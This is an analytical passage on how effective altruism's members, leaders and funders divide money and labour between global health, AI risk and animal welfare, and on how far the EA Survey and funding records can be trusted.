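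GiveWell's other donors explain more of global health's share of the money. In his 2019 estimates for 80,000 Hours, Todd attributed $105 million of the $185 million for global health to donors other than Open Philanthropy, nearly all of it through GiveWell. Open Philanthropy gave the remaining $80 million or so, which was 31% of its budget. Without the $105 million, global health's share of the movement's money would have been 26% instead of 44%.

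Most of that $105 million probably came from people outside the movement. Members who weren't billionaires gave an estimated $44 million to $78 million to all causes that year. If 55% of that went to global health, as in the 2020 survey, they supplied $24 million to $43 million, and other donors gave roughly three-fifths to three-quarters of the $105 million.

Todd thinks many GiveWell donors wouldn't fund the movement's other causes. That is plausible, but it is his impression of their motives. There is much better evidence for how much these donors give than for what else they would support.

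### Highly engaged members take the jobs

Highly engaged members rate AI risk above global poverty, and they also hold about four-fifths of the direct-work jobs, judging from the 2024 answers about full-time work.

Highly engaged respondents' preferences are strong enough to explain the pattern in jobs. In 2022, those who gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes outnumbered those who gave it only to near-term human causes by 3.6 to 1. In 2024, people in direct work reported working on AI risk, biosecurity and other existential risks 3.6 times as often as on global health. The exact match is partly luck, since the years and categories differ, but it suggests that people mostly work on the causes they favour.

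It is less clear why highly engaged people favour AI. In *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core*, Todd acknowledged that the link could be circular, because working for one of the movement's organisations counts as a sign of high engagement, and such a job may be hard to get without longtermist views. As a check, he looked at EA Forum users, a group anyone can join, and found similar preferences.

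A commenter called Denise suggested that people who disagreed with longtermism may have stopped identifying with the movement while continuing to donate and work as before. They would then show up in surveys as less engaged, or not at all. Another commenter knew more people who had changed their minds than people who had left. Denise replied that some of them might not agree that they had changed their minds, and that some people may have felt they had to seem longtermist to keep their access to the community. These are personal impressions, and a survey of current members can't count the people who left.

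### Why do members' own gifts favour global health?

Survey respondents gave more money to global poverty than to any other cause. GiveWell's donors from outside effective altruism can't explain this, because the respondents were members. The largest donors can't explain it either, because global poverty also had the most donors.

One explanation is that members who favour AI contribute their work, while members who favour global health contribute money. Some evidence from 2024 supports this. Less engaged members, who lean towards near-term human causes, were about twice as likely as highly engaged members to be earning to give, and more of them did good mainly by giving than in any other way.

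But this doesn't fully explain the difference. People who have taken the 10% Pledge favor longtermist causes more than other members do, yet in the 2020 survey far more of them had given to global poverty charities than to long-term and AI charities. People who worked for the movement's non-profits also gave a disproportionately large share of the money.

Some members who put AI first evidently still donate to poverty charities. Max Daniel, who later joined Open Philanthropy, guessed in 2019 that most longtermists gave to organisations chosen for their short-term benefits, and thought the symbolic value might justify it. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023), a study of the movement's rhetoric, quotes him. Donors might also have other reasons, such as finding a malaria charity easier to judge than an AI research group.

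### Global health can absorb more money per person

In Todd's 2019 figures, the movement spent about $1.4 million for each highly engaged person working on global poverty and $93,000 for each one working on AI risk. He suggested that global health was in "deployment" mode, with proven programmes ready to expand, while other causes were still building capacity and working out what to support.

A large grant can buy millions of malaria nets, which existing health workers then hand out. An AI research group first has to find researchers, and in 2019 few members had much experience in the field.

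From 2019 to 2025, spending on AI grew about twice as fast as spending on global health, which fits this explanation. But we would see the same growth if funders had simply become more worried about AI, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the earlier gap came from a shortage of good projects.

Another reason for the gap is that longtermist funders have spent their money more slowly. A reader of Todd's article noted that the best way to divide all resources may differ from the best way to divide this year's donations. Todd agreed, and said GiveWell's side of the movement was spending a larger fraction of its capital each year. A member could want 30% of all resources to go to AI and still be content with a smaller share of this year's spending.

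### How leaders would divide money and labour

Todd combined money and labour into one portfolio and compared it with the one leaders wanted. The leaders' figures come from a survey at the 2020 Coordination Forum, a meeting that he said had a high concentration of staff from longtermist organisations.

| Cause | Money, 2019 | Labour at $100,000 a year | Share of money and labour | Leaders' ideal share, 2020 |
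|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | $185 million | $13 million | 30% | 9% |
| AI risk | $40 million | $43 million | 13% | 28% |
| Meta, cause prioritisation and rationality | $26 million | $88 million | 17% | 23% |
| Animal welfare | $55 million | $22 million | 12% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | $41 million | $10 million | 8% | 9% |
| Broad longtermist work | Almost none | Under $10 million | 1% | 9% |

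Broad longtermist work means efforts such as improving how institutions make decisions. The table leaves out a few smaller categories.

The labour column is Todd's estimate of the number of highly engaged people in each cause, multiplied by his guess of $100,000 a year. If *v* is the value of a year's work in millions of dollars, the two shares are:

Global poverty: (185 + 133*v*) ÷ (416 + 2,357*v*)

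AI risk: (40 + 430*v*) ÷ (416 + 2,357*v*)

The results depend heavily on *v*:

| Value of a year's work | Global poverty | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 42% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 30% | 13% |
| $400,000 | 18% | 16% |
| $1 million | 11% | 17% |

The commenter who argued for a figure of about $400,000 guessed that more than 20 people in direct work could each make over $10 million a year if they switched to earning to give. The commenter added that these people had presumably chosen something more valuable. Todd found this plausible but said he mostly preferred to look at money and people separately.

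AI risk's combined share of money and labour exceeds global poverty's if a year's work is worth more than about $490,000. But AI's share stays below the 28% that leaders wanted at any price for labour, because it had only 10% of the money and 18% of the people. Global poverty's share stays above the 9% that leaders wanted unless a year's work is worth more than about $1.9 million. So two of Todd's conclusions, that AI had less than leaders wanted and global poverty had more, hold even if the price is wrong by a factor of ten.

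They also hold after allowing for the likely overcount of workers. If every cause had half as many workers as Todd's figure, global poverty would have 36% of the portfolio and AI 12%.

Todd hoped other causes would grow until the shares matched, without necessarily reducing what global health received. But if people could work on either global health or an under-resourced cause and weren't sure which suited them, he advised them to choose the under-resourced cause by default.

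### Have later preferences or spending closed the gap?

Leaders gave similar answers in other years. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) reports on a survey of executives, researchers and other experienced staff invited to that year's forum. On average, they wanted 54% of resources to go to longtermist causes, 24% to near-term causes and 20% to meta. The survey's organisers acknowledged that the event "did skew longtermist" and didn't represent the whole community.

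Todd found that the most engaged members had similar priorities to leaders. At level 5 of the engagement scale, 48% of members put a longtermist cause first and 24% a near-term one. At level 3, the most popular causes were global poverty (30%) and climate change (20%). Todd concluded that the main divide was between the core and newer or less involved members, rather than between leaders and the core.

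In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed the 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum. We can compare their answers with those of leaders in earlier years, with members' preferences and with actual spending:

| Whose figures | AI risk | Global health | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 2019 | Close to the 2024 figure | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| Leaders, 2020 | 28% | 9% | 8% |
| Leaders, 2024 | 26.8% | 15.7% | 14.7% |
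| Members, 2023 | 23.2% | 29.7% | 18.7% |
| Actual money, 2025 | 20–26% | 52% | 8% |

The 2024 figures for leaders and the 2023 figures for members cover farmed animals only.

By 2025, AI's share of the money was close to what members wanted and at most a few points below what leaders wanted. Global health still received nearly twice the share members wanted and more than three times the share leaders wanted. Animal welfare received about half of what either group wanted.

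The leaders disagreed widely in 2024, with individual answers ranging from about 5% to 45% for AI and from about 5% to 40% for global health. With only 25 people, a different guest list could easily change the averages, so global health's share may have risen since 2019 because different people attended, not because leaders changed their minds. The organisers had chosen attendees partly for their role in decisions about branding and funding, and gave them 30 minutes for the whole survey.

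### Should spending follow the surveys?

In January 2026, a fundraiser for animal advocacy argued on the EA Forum that the movement was neglecting animals by its own standards. Judging by surveys, members and leaders thought animal advocacy should get 18% to 24% of resources, but it received about 7% of the money. Nearly four times as many people worked on existential risks as on animals.

The fundraiser considered several explanations and thought Coefficient Giving's influence was a poor one, because Coefficient Giving gave animals a larger share of its money than the movement as a whole did. Donors may find it easier to care about poor people than about chickens or fish. Leaders may also have sounded more absolute in their support for AI work than they intended, so that people overlooked their support for animals.

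One commenter replied that the last explanation made little sense, since AI also received less than the surveys recommended, and that the question was why global health received so much more. The figures above partly support this. Global health was the only one of the three causes that received far more money than either group wanted, but AI's shortfall had nearly closed by 2025.

Others disagreed that spending should match survey results. One argued that good judgement about causes should determine spending, that many members haven't thought hard about the question, and that leading the movement doesn't by itself qualify someone to decide. The fundraiser agreed that members shouldn't allocate money by vote, but doubted that the current split came from experts with good judgement, and thought it probably also reflected the tastes of very rich donors and each cause's ability to raise money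 elsewhere. On this view, surveys are a flawed but useful check on the split.

In 2024, a reader of Todd's article suggested that the spending might show what members really valued, whereas Todd had treated leaders' answers as the ideal and the spending as the thing to correct. The reader noted that about two-thirds of the donations that Giving What We Can recorded from 2020 to 2022 went to global health and animal welfare, and also argued that leaders deserved much less deference after FTX collapsed.

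Better data on the gap between members' opinions, jobs and money wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about whose judgement to trust. The movement's total spending is weak evidence of what members really prefer, because they supply so little of the money, but their own gifts are stronger evidence.

### Does the movement have a public face and a hidden core?

Some critics think the mismatch is deliberate. They argue that the movement presents itself to the public as a way of relieving poverty while its core members work on AI.

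An early complaint came from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who wrote in Vox after attending an effective altruism conference that a movement once mostly about poverty was "becoming more and more about funding computer science research" to prevent an AI catastrophe. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply from within the movement, argued that questioning accepted views about how to do good had always been part of effective altruism.

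Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues there was no drift because the founders cared about AI and existential risk from the start. She observed the movement's online spaces for four years without taking part, and based her paper on 4,836 public texts, including 849 from the EA Forum.

She argues that the movement uses the same phrases to mean different things to different audiences. Newcomers take "impartiality" to mean caring about people however far away they live, which leads them to support malaria nets, while the core takes it to mean caring about people however far in the future they live, which leads them to support AI safety. Because the words stay the same, a recruit can move from one cause to the other in small steps. She connects this to the "funnel" that the Centre for Effective Altruism used to describe its outreach, with a wide audience at the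 top and a small, committed core at the bottom.

Gleiberman's best evidence is what prominent people wrote to others in the movement. In 2011, a high-school student wrote on a utilitarian forum that the group that became 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved". A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can replied that this was the right public message, and that the group should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in 2015 that "xrisk cannot be the public face of EA". Jonas Vollmer said in 2018 that his fundraising group prioritised the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* draws on her work to accuse the movement's leaders of openly planning a deception.

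These quotations show that some influential people favoured leading with poverty for tactical reasons, but not how many agreed. Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and posts about outreach, which helped her find such remarks but makes it hard to tell how common they were. She also quotes people who objected to the tactic, and a member who took years to accept longtermism but "never felt duped".

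Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments for helping the distant poor inspired many members, warned that making existential risk the public face of effective altruism could threaten its broad base, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 cause prioritization*. Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours now stated its real priorities directly instead of leading with more popular causes, partly because people had felt misled when they discovered them.

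The survey data fit Gleiberman's account but don't prove it. Most members who switched causes had started with global poverty, which we would expect from either a deliberate funnel or honest persuasion. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that 57% of respondents to the 2023 supplementary survey thought they would probably have got involved even if the movement had done little on the causes they cared about most at the time. Nearly a third thought they probably wouldn't have. A switch of causes would presumably matter most to this second group.

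People who deny that AI dominates effective altruism usually cite its funding. *EA is more than longtermism* used the grants of Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 60% of the movement's funds in 2021. Global health had received the majority of Open Philanthropy's spending since 2012 and was still the largest area from January 2021, though AI had become a closer second. Criminal justice reform and farmed animal welfare came next. The post concluded that the movement was "not just longtermism", but added that grants don't give a full picture of the community's priorities. Todd similarly wrote of his 2019 figures that it was unfair to say AI dominated the movement when it received 10% of the funding.

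Gleiberman and her critics use different measures, and each side can be right about its own. Gleiberman relies on the beliefs and careers of leaders and highly engaged members, and treats people who mainly give to poverty charities as only partly inside the movement. Her paper describes individual grants and more than $44 million of property purchases, but doesn't divide total spending by cause. Her critics rely on total spending, much of which comes from GiveWell donors who would belong to the public audience in her account. A commenter on *Is EA half AI* thought most leaders had long considered AI the most important cause, but noted that plenty of the movement's money still went to global health.

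Gleiberman argues that the founders and core leaders saw poverty relief as "merely a first step in converting new recruits", and that the core now supports it mainly for the sake of the movement's reputation. Open Philanthropy's spending counts against this, because the organisation is central to the movement and its grants don't depend on GiveWell's public appeal. It gave global health about $80 million in 2019 and, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, about $350 million in 2025, far more than a token gesture would require. The leaders surveyed in 2024 also wanted global health to get a larger share of the money than any specific cause except AI.

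## How far can the survey answers be trusted?

The surveys show fairly reliably which causes have wide support and how casual members differ from committed ones. They can't measure the share for AI risk or global poverty to within a few percentage points, and the donation figures are even less reliable because most donors didn't say where they gave. The first five errors below affect the surveys, and the last two affect funding records.

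| Source of error | AI risk's share | Global poverty's share |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged members answer more often | Probably too high | Probably too low |
| Most donors name no cause | Unknown | Unknown |
| The 2020 analysis counted only two AI recipients | Too low | Little effect |
| Members misremember or exaggerate their gifts | Unknown | Unknown |
| A few people give most of the money | Unknown (dollars only) | Unknown (dollars only) |
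| Funders keep some grants private | Too low | Slightly too high |
| Two organisations report the same grant | Too low | Too high |

### Who answers

The EA Survey relies on volunteers because a poll of the general public would find too few effective altruists. In one survey of about 6,000 people, only about 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and perhaps one to three of those seemed to have any real involvement.

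Pollsters usually correct a lopsided sample by weighting it. If young people are 20% of voters but only 10% of a sample, each young respondent counts double. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that this doesn't work here because there is no census of effective altruists, so nobody knows the right weights. Even perfect weights would leave an error if the casual members who ignored the survey had different views from those who took it.

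Rethink Priorities can estimate response rates for a few groups of known size. In 2019, the rate was about 40% for highly engaged people, ranging from 31% to 50% across some of the largest local groups. In 2018, it was 19% for pledge takers. There is no such estimate for less engaged members.

Nobody has published a response rate for the 2024 survey, which had 42% fewer respondents than the 2022 survey. By the Centre for Effective Altruism's count, the movement shrank only moderately over those years, so a lower response rate probably explains much of the drop. The drop doesn't seem to have skewed the sample much further towards highly engaged people, who made up 55% of respondents in 2022 and about 57% of those who answered the 2024 question on dividing resources.

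That is still probably too many. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, give separate averages for more and less engaged respondents, which makes it possible to see how the overall result depends on the mix:

| Assumed share of members who are less engaged | Near-term human causes | Longtermist causes |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (as in the sample) | 37% | 35% |
| 64% (the central 2019 estimate) | 40% | 33% |
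| 80% | 43% | 32% |
| 100% | 46% | 30% |

Less engaged respondents allocated 45.8% of resources to near-term human causes, and more engaged respondents allocated 29.6%. If 80% of members are less engaged, the overall share for these causes is about 43%. Longtermist causes get a larger share than near-term human causes only if fewer than about 37% of members are less engaged, which is unlikely. If AI risk receives three-fifths of the longtermist share, as in 2023, it gets about 21% of resources in the sample, but 19% if 80% of members are less engaged.

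The survey overrepresents committed members, which probably exaggerates support for AI risk, but only by a few points. This estimate assumes that the less engaged people who answered think like those who didn't. There is also some reason to doubt the size of the correction, because *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that the 2023 allocations "did not dramatically differ" when the analysts looked only at highly engaged respondents.

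### Checks against other samples

The strongest early criticism of the survey came from a commenter called Greg, replying to *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. LessWrong had put the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can hadn't emailed it to members. Greg expected this to inflate support for work on AI and existential risk, and wouldn't have been surprised if LessWrong readers were over-represented by a factor of three.

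The 2014 data suggest that even an error that large would have had a small effect. Among people who arrived through LessWrong, 45.5% supported work on existential risk and 65.6% supported work on poverty. The figures were 40.0% and 75.8% for people from the main Facebook group, and 33.9% and 71.1% for people the organisers had contacted personally. Cutting the weight of the LessWrong group to a third lowers support for existential risk work across the three groups from 41% to 39%, and raises support for poverty work from 70% to 72%. But reweighting these groups can't correct for the absence of people the survey never reached, such as most of Giving What We Can's members.

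The 2014 team also messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group, offering them a chance to win $250, and got 28 replies. Of those who replied, 75% supported work on poverty and 39% supported work on existential risk, almost the same as among the Facebook members who had volunteered. This is mildly reassuring, but with 28 people the true figures could easily be 15 points higher or lower, and 86% of those messaged didn't reply.

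Another comparison casts more doubt on the donation figures. Non-students who came to the 2014 survey through LessWrong reported a median gift of $1,000, while non-students who identified as effective altruists in LessWrong's own survey the year before reported a median of $50. The two surveys asked about different years, but a gap that wide suggests that generous people were much more likely than others to take a survey about effective altruism.

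A later check in McGeoch and Hurford's *EA Survey 2017 Series* found a smaller difference. It compared the EA Survey's respondents with effective altruists in a survey of 5,500 readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. The two groups had similar demographics, though the EA Survey's respondents gave slightly more and earned slightly less. The series also found that people who reached the EA Survey by different routes favoured different causes but gave similar amounts. Over-sampling one route would therefore distort the results on causes more than those on donation size.

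In 2020 the team recorded whether each respondent gave at least one longtermist cause their highest rating, either alone or tied with another cause. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* breaks the answers down by how people reached the survey:

| Route to the survey | People | Gave a longtermist cause their highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| EA Forum | 407 | 57% |
| Local groups | 313 | 51% |
| 80,000 Hours | 465 | 50% |
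| LessWrong and Slate Star Codex | 90 | 46% |
| Giving What We Can | 37 | 25% |
| Everyone | 2,044 | 51% |

By then the people arriving from LessWrong and Slate Star Codex were slightly less likely than average to favour a longtermist cause, so over-sampling them would no longer have inflated the result. However, while people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge lean towards longtermist causes in the survey as a whole, the few respondents who came through Giving What We Can's own link leaned strongly the other way. The thousands of pledge takers who don't take the survey may therefore care more about global poverty than those who do. This is only a hint, because the figure is based on at most 37 people.

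The team also compared eager and reluctant respondents, since people who take one survey but refuse the next may resemble people who take none. Among those who didn't want another EA Survey, 46% gave a longtermist cause their highest rating, compared with 53% of those willing to take further surveys of any kind. The results again probably overstate support for longtermist causes, by several percentage points at most if the comparison is a fair guide.

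Another survey, from 2024, found different views among the movement's active members. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 250 people who each spent more than five hours a week on a cause rated AI risk as less promising than global health and animal welfare. About 35% disagreed that the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was positive, and about 30% agreed.

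Moss replied that in the EA Survey's larger sample, people who worked for the movement's organisations or did direct work gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. He also pointed out that calling a cause "promising" isn't the same as saying it should get resources, because the word can suggest a venture at an early stage. The rival survey's team agreed that the EA Survey's results were a better guide to action, but stood by its own results. Both samples consisted of volunteers, so neither is conclusive. The EA Survey's larger sample and clearer question are reasons to favour Moss's view, but the disagreement shows that AI's lead among active members can depend on how researchers recruit respondents and which questions they ask.

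### Donors who didn't say where they gave

In the 2020 survey, about 1,141 people reported a gift, but only 429 named a cause. The other 712 or so could have given to anything. Assuming that none of them gave to a cause, and then that all of them did, gives the lowest and highest possible share of donors:

| Assumption about the 712 | Gave to global poverty | Gave to long-term and AI charities |
|---|---|---|
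| None gave to the cause | 23% | 7% |
| They gave like the 429 | 62% | 18% |
| All gave to the cause | 86% | 69% |

The two ranges overlap, so the answers alone don't prove that more donors gave to global poverty than to AI. But to match global poverty's total, AI would need 188 more donors than global poverty among the 712, a lead of 26 percentage points. Among people who named a cause, global poverty led by 44 points.

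The truth is probably far from either extreme. Either one would require hundreds of people who skipped the question to have all chosen the same cause, when those who answered chose many different ones. Global poverty charities also led in every earlier survey, including those in which more people named charities. Many people may have skipped the question because listing gifts one charity at a time is tedious, regardless of which causes they support.

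The survey doesn't show where the people who skipped the question gave. Some may have given only to a local hospital, a church or a university, in which case the true shares for both causes are lower than 62% and 18%. Others may have funded an AI researcher or a small group that wasn't on the list and not written it in, which would make the AI figure too low. A very rich donor might skip the question for privacy.

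A moderate assumption is that 40% to 75% of the 712 gave to global poverty and 10% to 35% gave to AI. On that assumption, 48% to 70% of all donors gave to global poverty and 13% to 29% gave to AI. The assumption is a judgement about what is plausible, and other assumptions would give different ranges.

The upper limits in the table may also be slightly too low. Rethink Priorities' analysis code counts people among the 429 if they filled in any of the charity boxes, even with a zero. If 40 of them had entered only zeros, 752 donors would have no known cause, and the upper limits would rise to 89% and 73%.

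### How accurate are the reported gifts?

The 2020 survey ran from mid-November 2020 to early January 2021 and asked about gifts made in 2019, so some respondents were recalling payments almost two years old. Many people also keep their records by tax year, which starts in April in Britain and in July in Australia. A donor who gives 10% of their income each tax year might appear to give 8% in one calendar year and 13% in the next. Some British donors may have left out Gift Aid, a government top-up that adds 25% to a taxpayer's gift.

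Respondents don't have to show receipts, so anyone who wants to look generous can overstate their donations. The survey team catches only absurd answers, such as a gift in the billions. There is no obvious reason why memory lapses or boasting would skew the answers toward either AI or global poverty.

Missing incomes affect estimates of how generous members are. Many respondents did not state their income, or stated an implausibly small one. Rethink Priorities filled in or replaced these incomes with the typical income of people in the same country with the same student status, and set a minimum of $5,000. This lowered the median share of income donated from 3.0% to 2.0%, and the proportion giving at least a tenth from 25.6% to 20%. Because the incomes are guesses, both sets of figures are uncertain.

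One or two unusual answers can also distort an average. People who reached the 2020 survey through a link someone had shared with them gave an average of 48% of their income, compared with 3% to 10% for every other main source. Their median was only 2%, the same as for the whole sample. The high average may come from one person who had recently sold a company, inherited money or mistyped a number. A few people can distort dollar totals too. Six people with incomes of at least $1 million gave 35% of all the money reported, so a cause's share of donors is more reliable than its share of dollars.

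### Do members give what they plan to?

Comparing members' planned gifts with the gifts they later reported is one way to test whether their answers are wishful. The 441 people matched across the 2019 and 2020 surveys reported giving slightly more than they had planned at the median, and $1,139 more on average. One statistical test indicated that this excess was unlikely to be due to chance, but a second was less conclusive. The correlation between planned and reported gifts was 0.95.

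In the whole samples, by contrast, the median gift was roughly $300 to $600 lower than the median plan when Rethink Priorities combined gifts from 2018 and 2019. The median gift was also below the median plan among people who had taken the 10% Pledge and among those involved since before 2019.

This is probably because people who had kept to their plans were more willing to take the next survey. Someone who had planned to give $1,000 but gave only $100 may have felt embarrassed or lost interest.

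That explains why the matched group did well, but it doesn't fully explain the shortfall elsewhere. People who dropped out aren't in the later survey, so any small gifts they made can't lower its median. The later sample must also have included many people who gave less than the earlier respondents had planned to. The whole-sample comparison can't show whether these people fell short of their own plans or were poorer or less committed to begin with.

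The matched group is also a weaker test than it looks, because the 2019 survey opened in August, when respondents already knew much of what they would give that year. Both figures also came from the same people, so someone who remembered planning to give $2,000 might report giving $2,000 without checking. The close match shows that these members' answers were consistent, but confirming their accuracy would require receipts.

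Pledge takers' answers are better evidence that respondents are honest. Rethink Priorities cites an analysis of the 2018 survey, which found that about 40% of self-reported pledge takers gave figures inconsistent with keeping the pledge. In 2020, about 60% of people who had ever taken the pledge reported giving less than 10%, excluding those with very low incomes. If people were mostly saying what they thought they should, far more of them would have reported exactly 10%.

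Not all of these people had broken their pledge. Some Americans, for example, combine two years of gifts into one for tax reasons. But according to the original analysis, the main cause was probably people gradually giving up the pledge. The number of pledge takers is therefore a poor guide to how much they give each year.

### What a change between two surveys can mean

Suppose a movement has 100 members, half of whom prioritise global poverty and half AI risk. If 20 of those who prioritise global poverty leave, support for AI risk rises from 50% to 62.5% even though nobody has changed their mind. Measured support could also rise if new members favour AI risk, or if a website that AI researchers read links to the survey.

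The survey's respondents changed a lot between 2022 and 2024. About nine in ten respondents to the 2022 survey logged in or gave an email address, so the team could look for them in the 2024 responses. It didn't find about 77% of them. The roughly 730 it did find made up about a third of the 2024 sample. Some of the missing people had probably left the movement, but many may just have skipped the survey or used a different address.

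Matching respondents across years can help to separate these explanations, as it did for politics. The share of respondents on the left fell between 2022 and 2024. Some of that shift came from people changing how they described themselves, since 27% of the left-wing respondents who could be matched placed themselves on the centre-left in 2024. People on the left were only slightly more likely than people in the centre to disappear from the data, although a reader had suggested that left-wing members quit after the movement's scandals.

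For causes, Pedersen and Moss report only how the yearly averages changed. The best evidence that individual members changed their minds is older and comes from the 184 people whom Hurford and Barnett followed, and from the 42% of respondents in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* who said they had changed their main cause. Both sources leave out people who had already left the movement, so they probably overstate how much persuasion shifted it towards AI and understate any shift caused by departures.

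The share of highly engaged respondents rose by 11 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, but this can't explain much. Judging by the gap between more and less engaged people in 2024, a rise of that size would add only about one point to the longtermist share of resources and take about two points from near-term human causes.

Changes to the questions can be more misleading. The 2019 survey asked which career paths people planned to follow, while the 2020 survey asked which option best described their current career. The number of members earning to give seemed to drop steeply between the two surveys, but Rethink Priorities thinks the real drop was smaller than it looked. The measure of support for longtermism also changed, from an average of people's ratings of several causes in 2022 to the way respondents divided up a budget in 2024. Pedersen and Moss warn against treating the second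 measure as a replacement for the first.

Even when a question's wording stays the same, people may use the rating scale differently from one year to the next. Ratings for most causes rose together until 2020 and then moved apart. More generous scoring would have raised every cause's rating without any change in priorities. A cause's rank relative to others in the same year is therefore more reliable than a small rise in its score. AI risk's gain on global poverty since 2015 is much too large and steady for these problems to explain, but a change of a few points between two surveys may not reflect a real change in priorities.

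### What funding records can check

Charities' funding records don't depend on donors' memory or willingness to fill in a survey. They show that global health charities attract far more donors and money than the EA Survey captures. GiveWell's donors gave over $150 million to its recommended charities in 2019, while survey respondents reported giving $1.7 million to global poverty charities.

Donation records can't confirm that 62% of members gave to global poverty, because charities don't ask donors whether they are effective altruists. Giving What We Can's records come closest, since its donors have at least made a pledge or used its website. But some of its members say they have kept the pledge for years without recording their gifts, because the pledge doesn't require it. Gifts to individuals or unregistered projects are especially likely to be missing. The records understate AI's share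 if those gifts go disproportionately to AI work, but nobody knows whether they do.

Published grant lists have a clearer bias. They make AI's share look too low because they omit many of Coefficient Giving's grants for catastrophic risks and can include some global health grants twice, under both Coefficient Giving and GiveWell.

Estimates based on much the same records can differ widely. Around the time of the 2020 survey, one estimate of the movement's annual funding, based on four organisations' published figures, was $263 million. Todd's estimate, which also covered other donors, was about $420 million. Funding records are still the best evidence of where the money goes, if someone has asked the large funders what the records omit. The most direct evidence of where ordinary members give is still the answers of the 429 people who named a cause in 2020.
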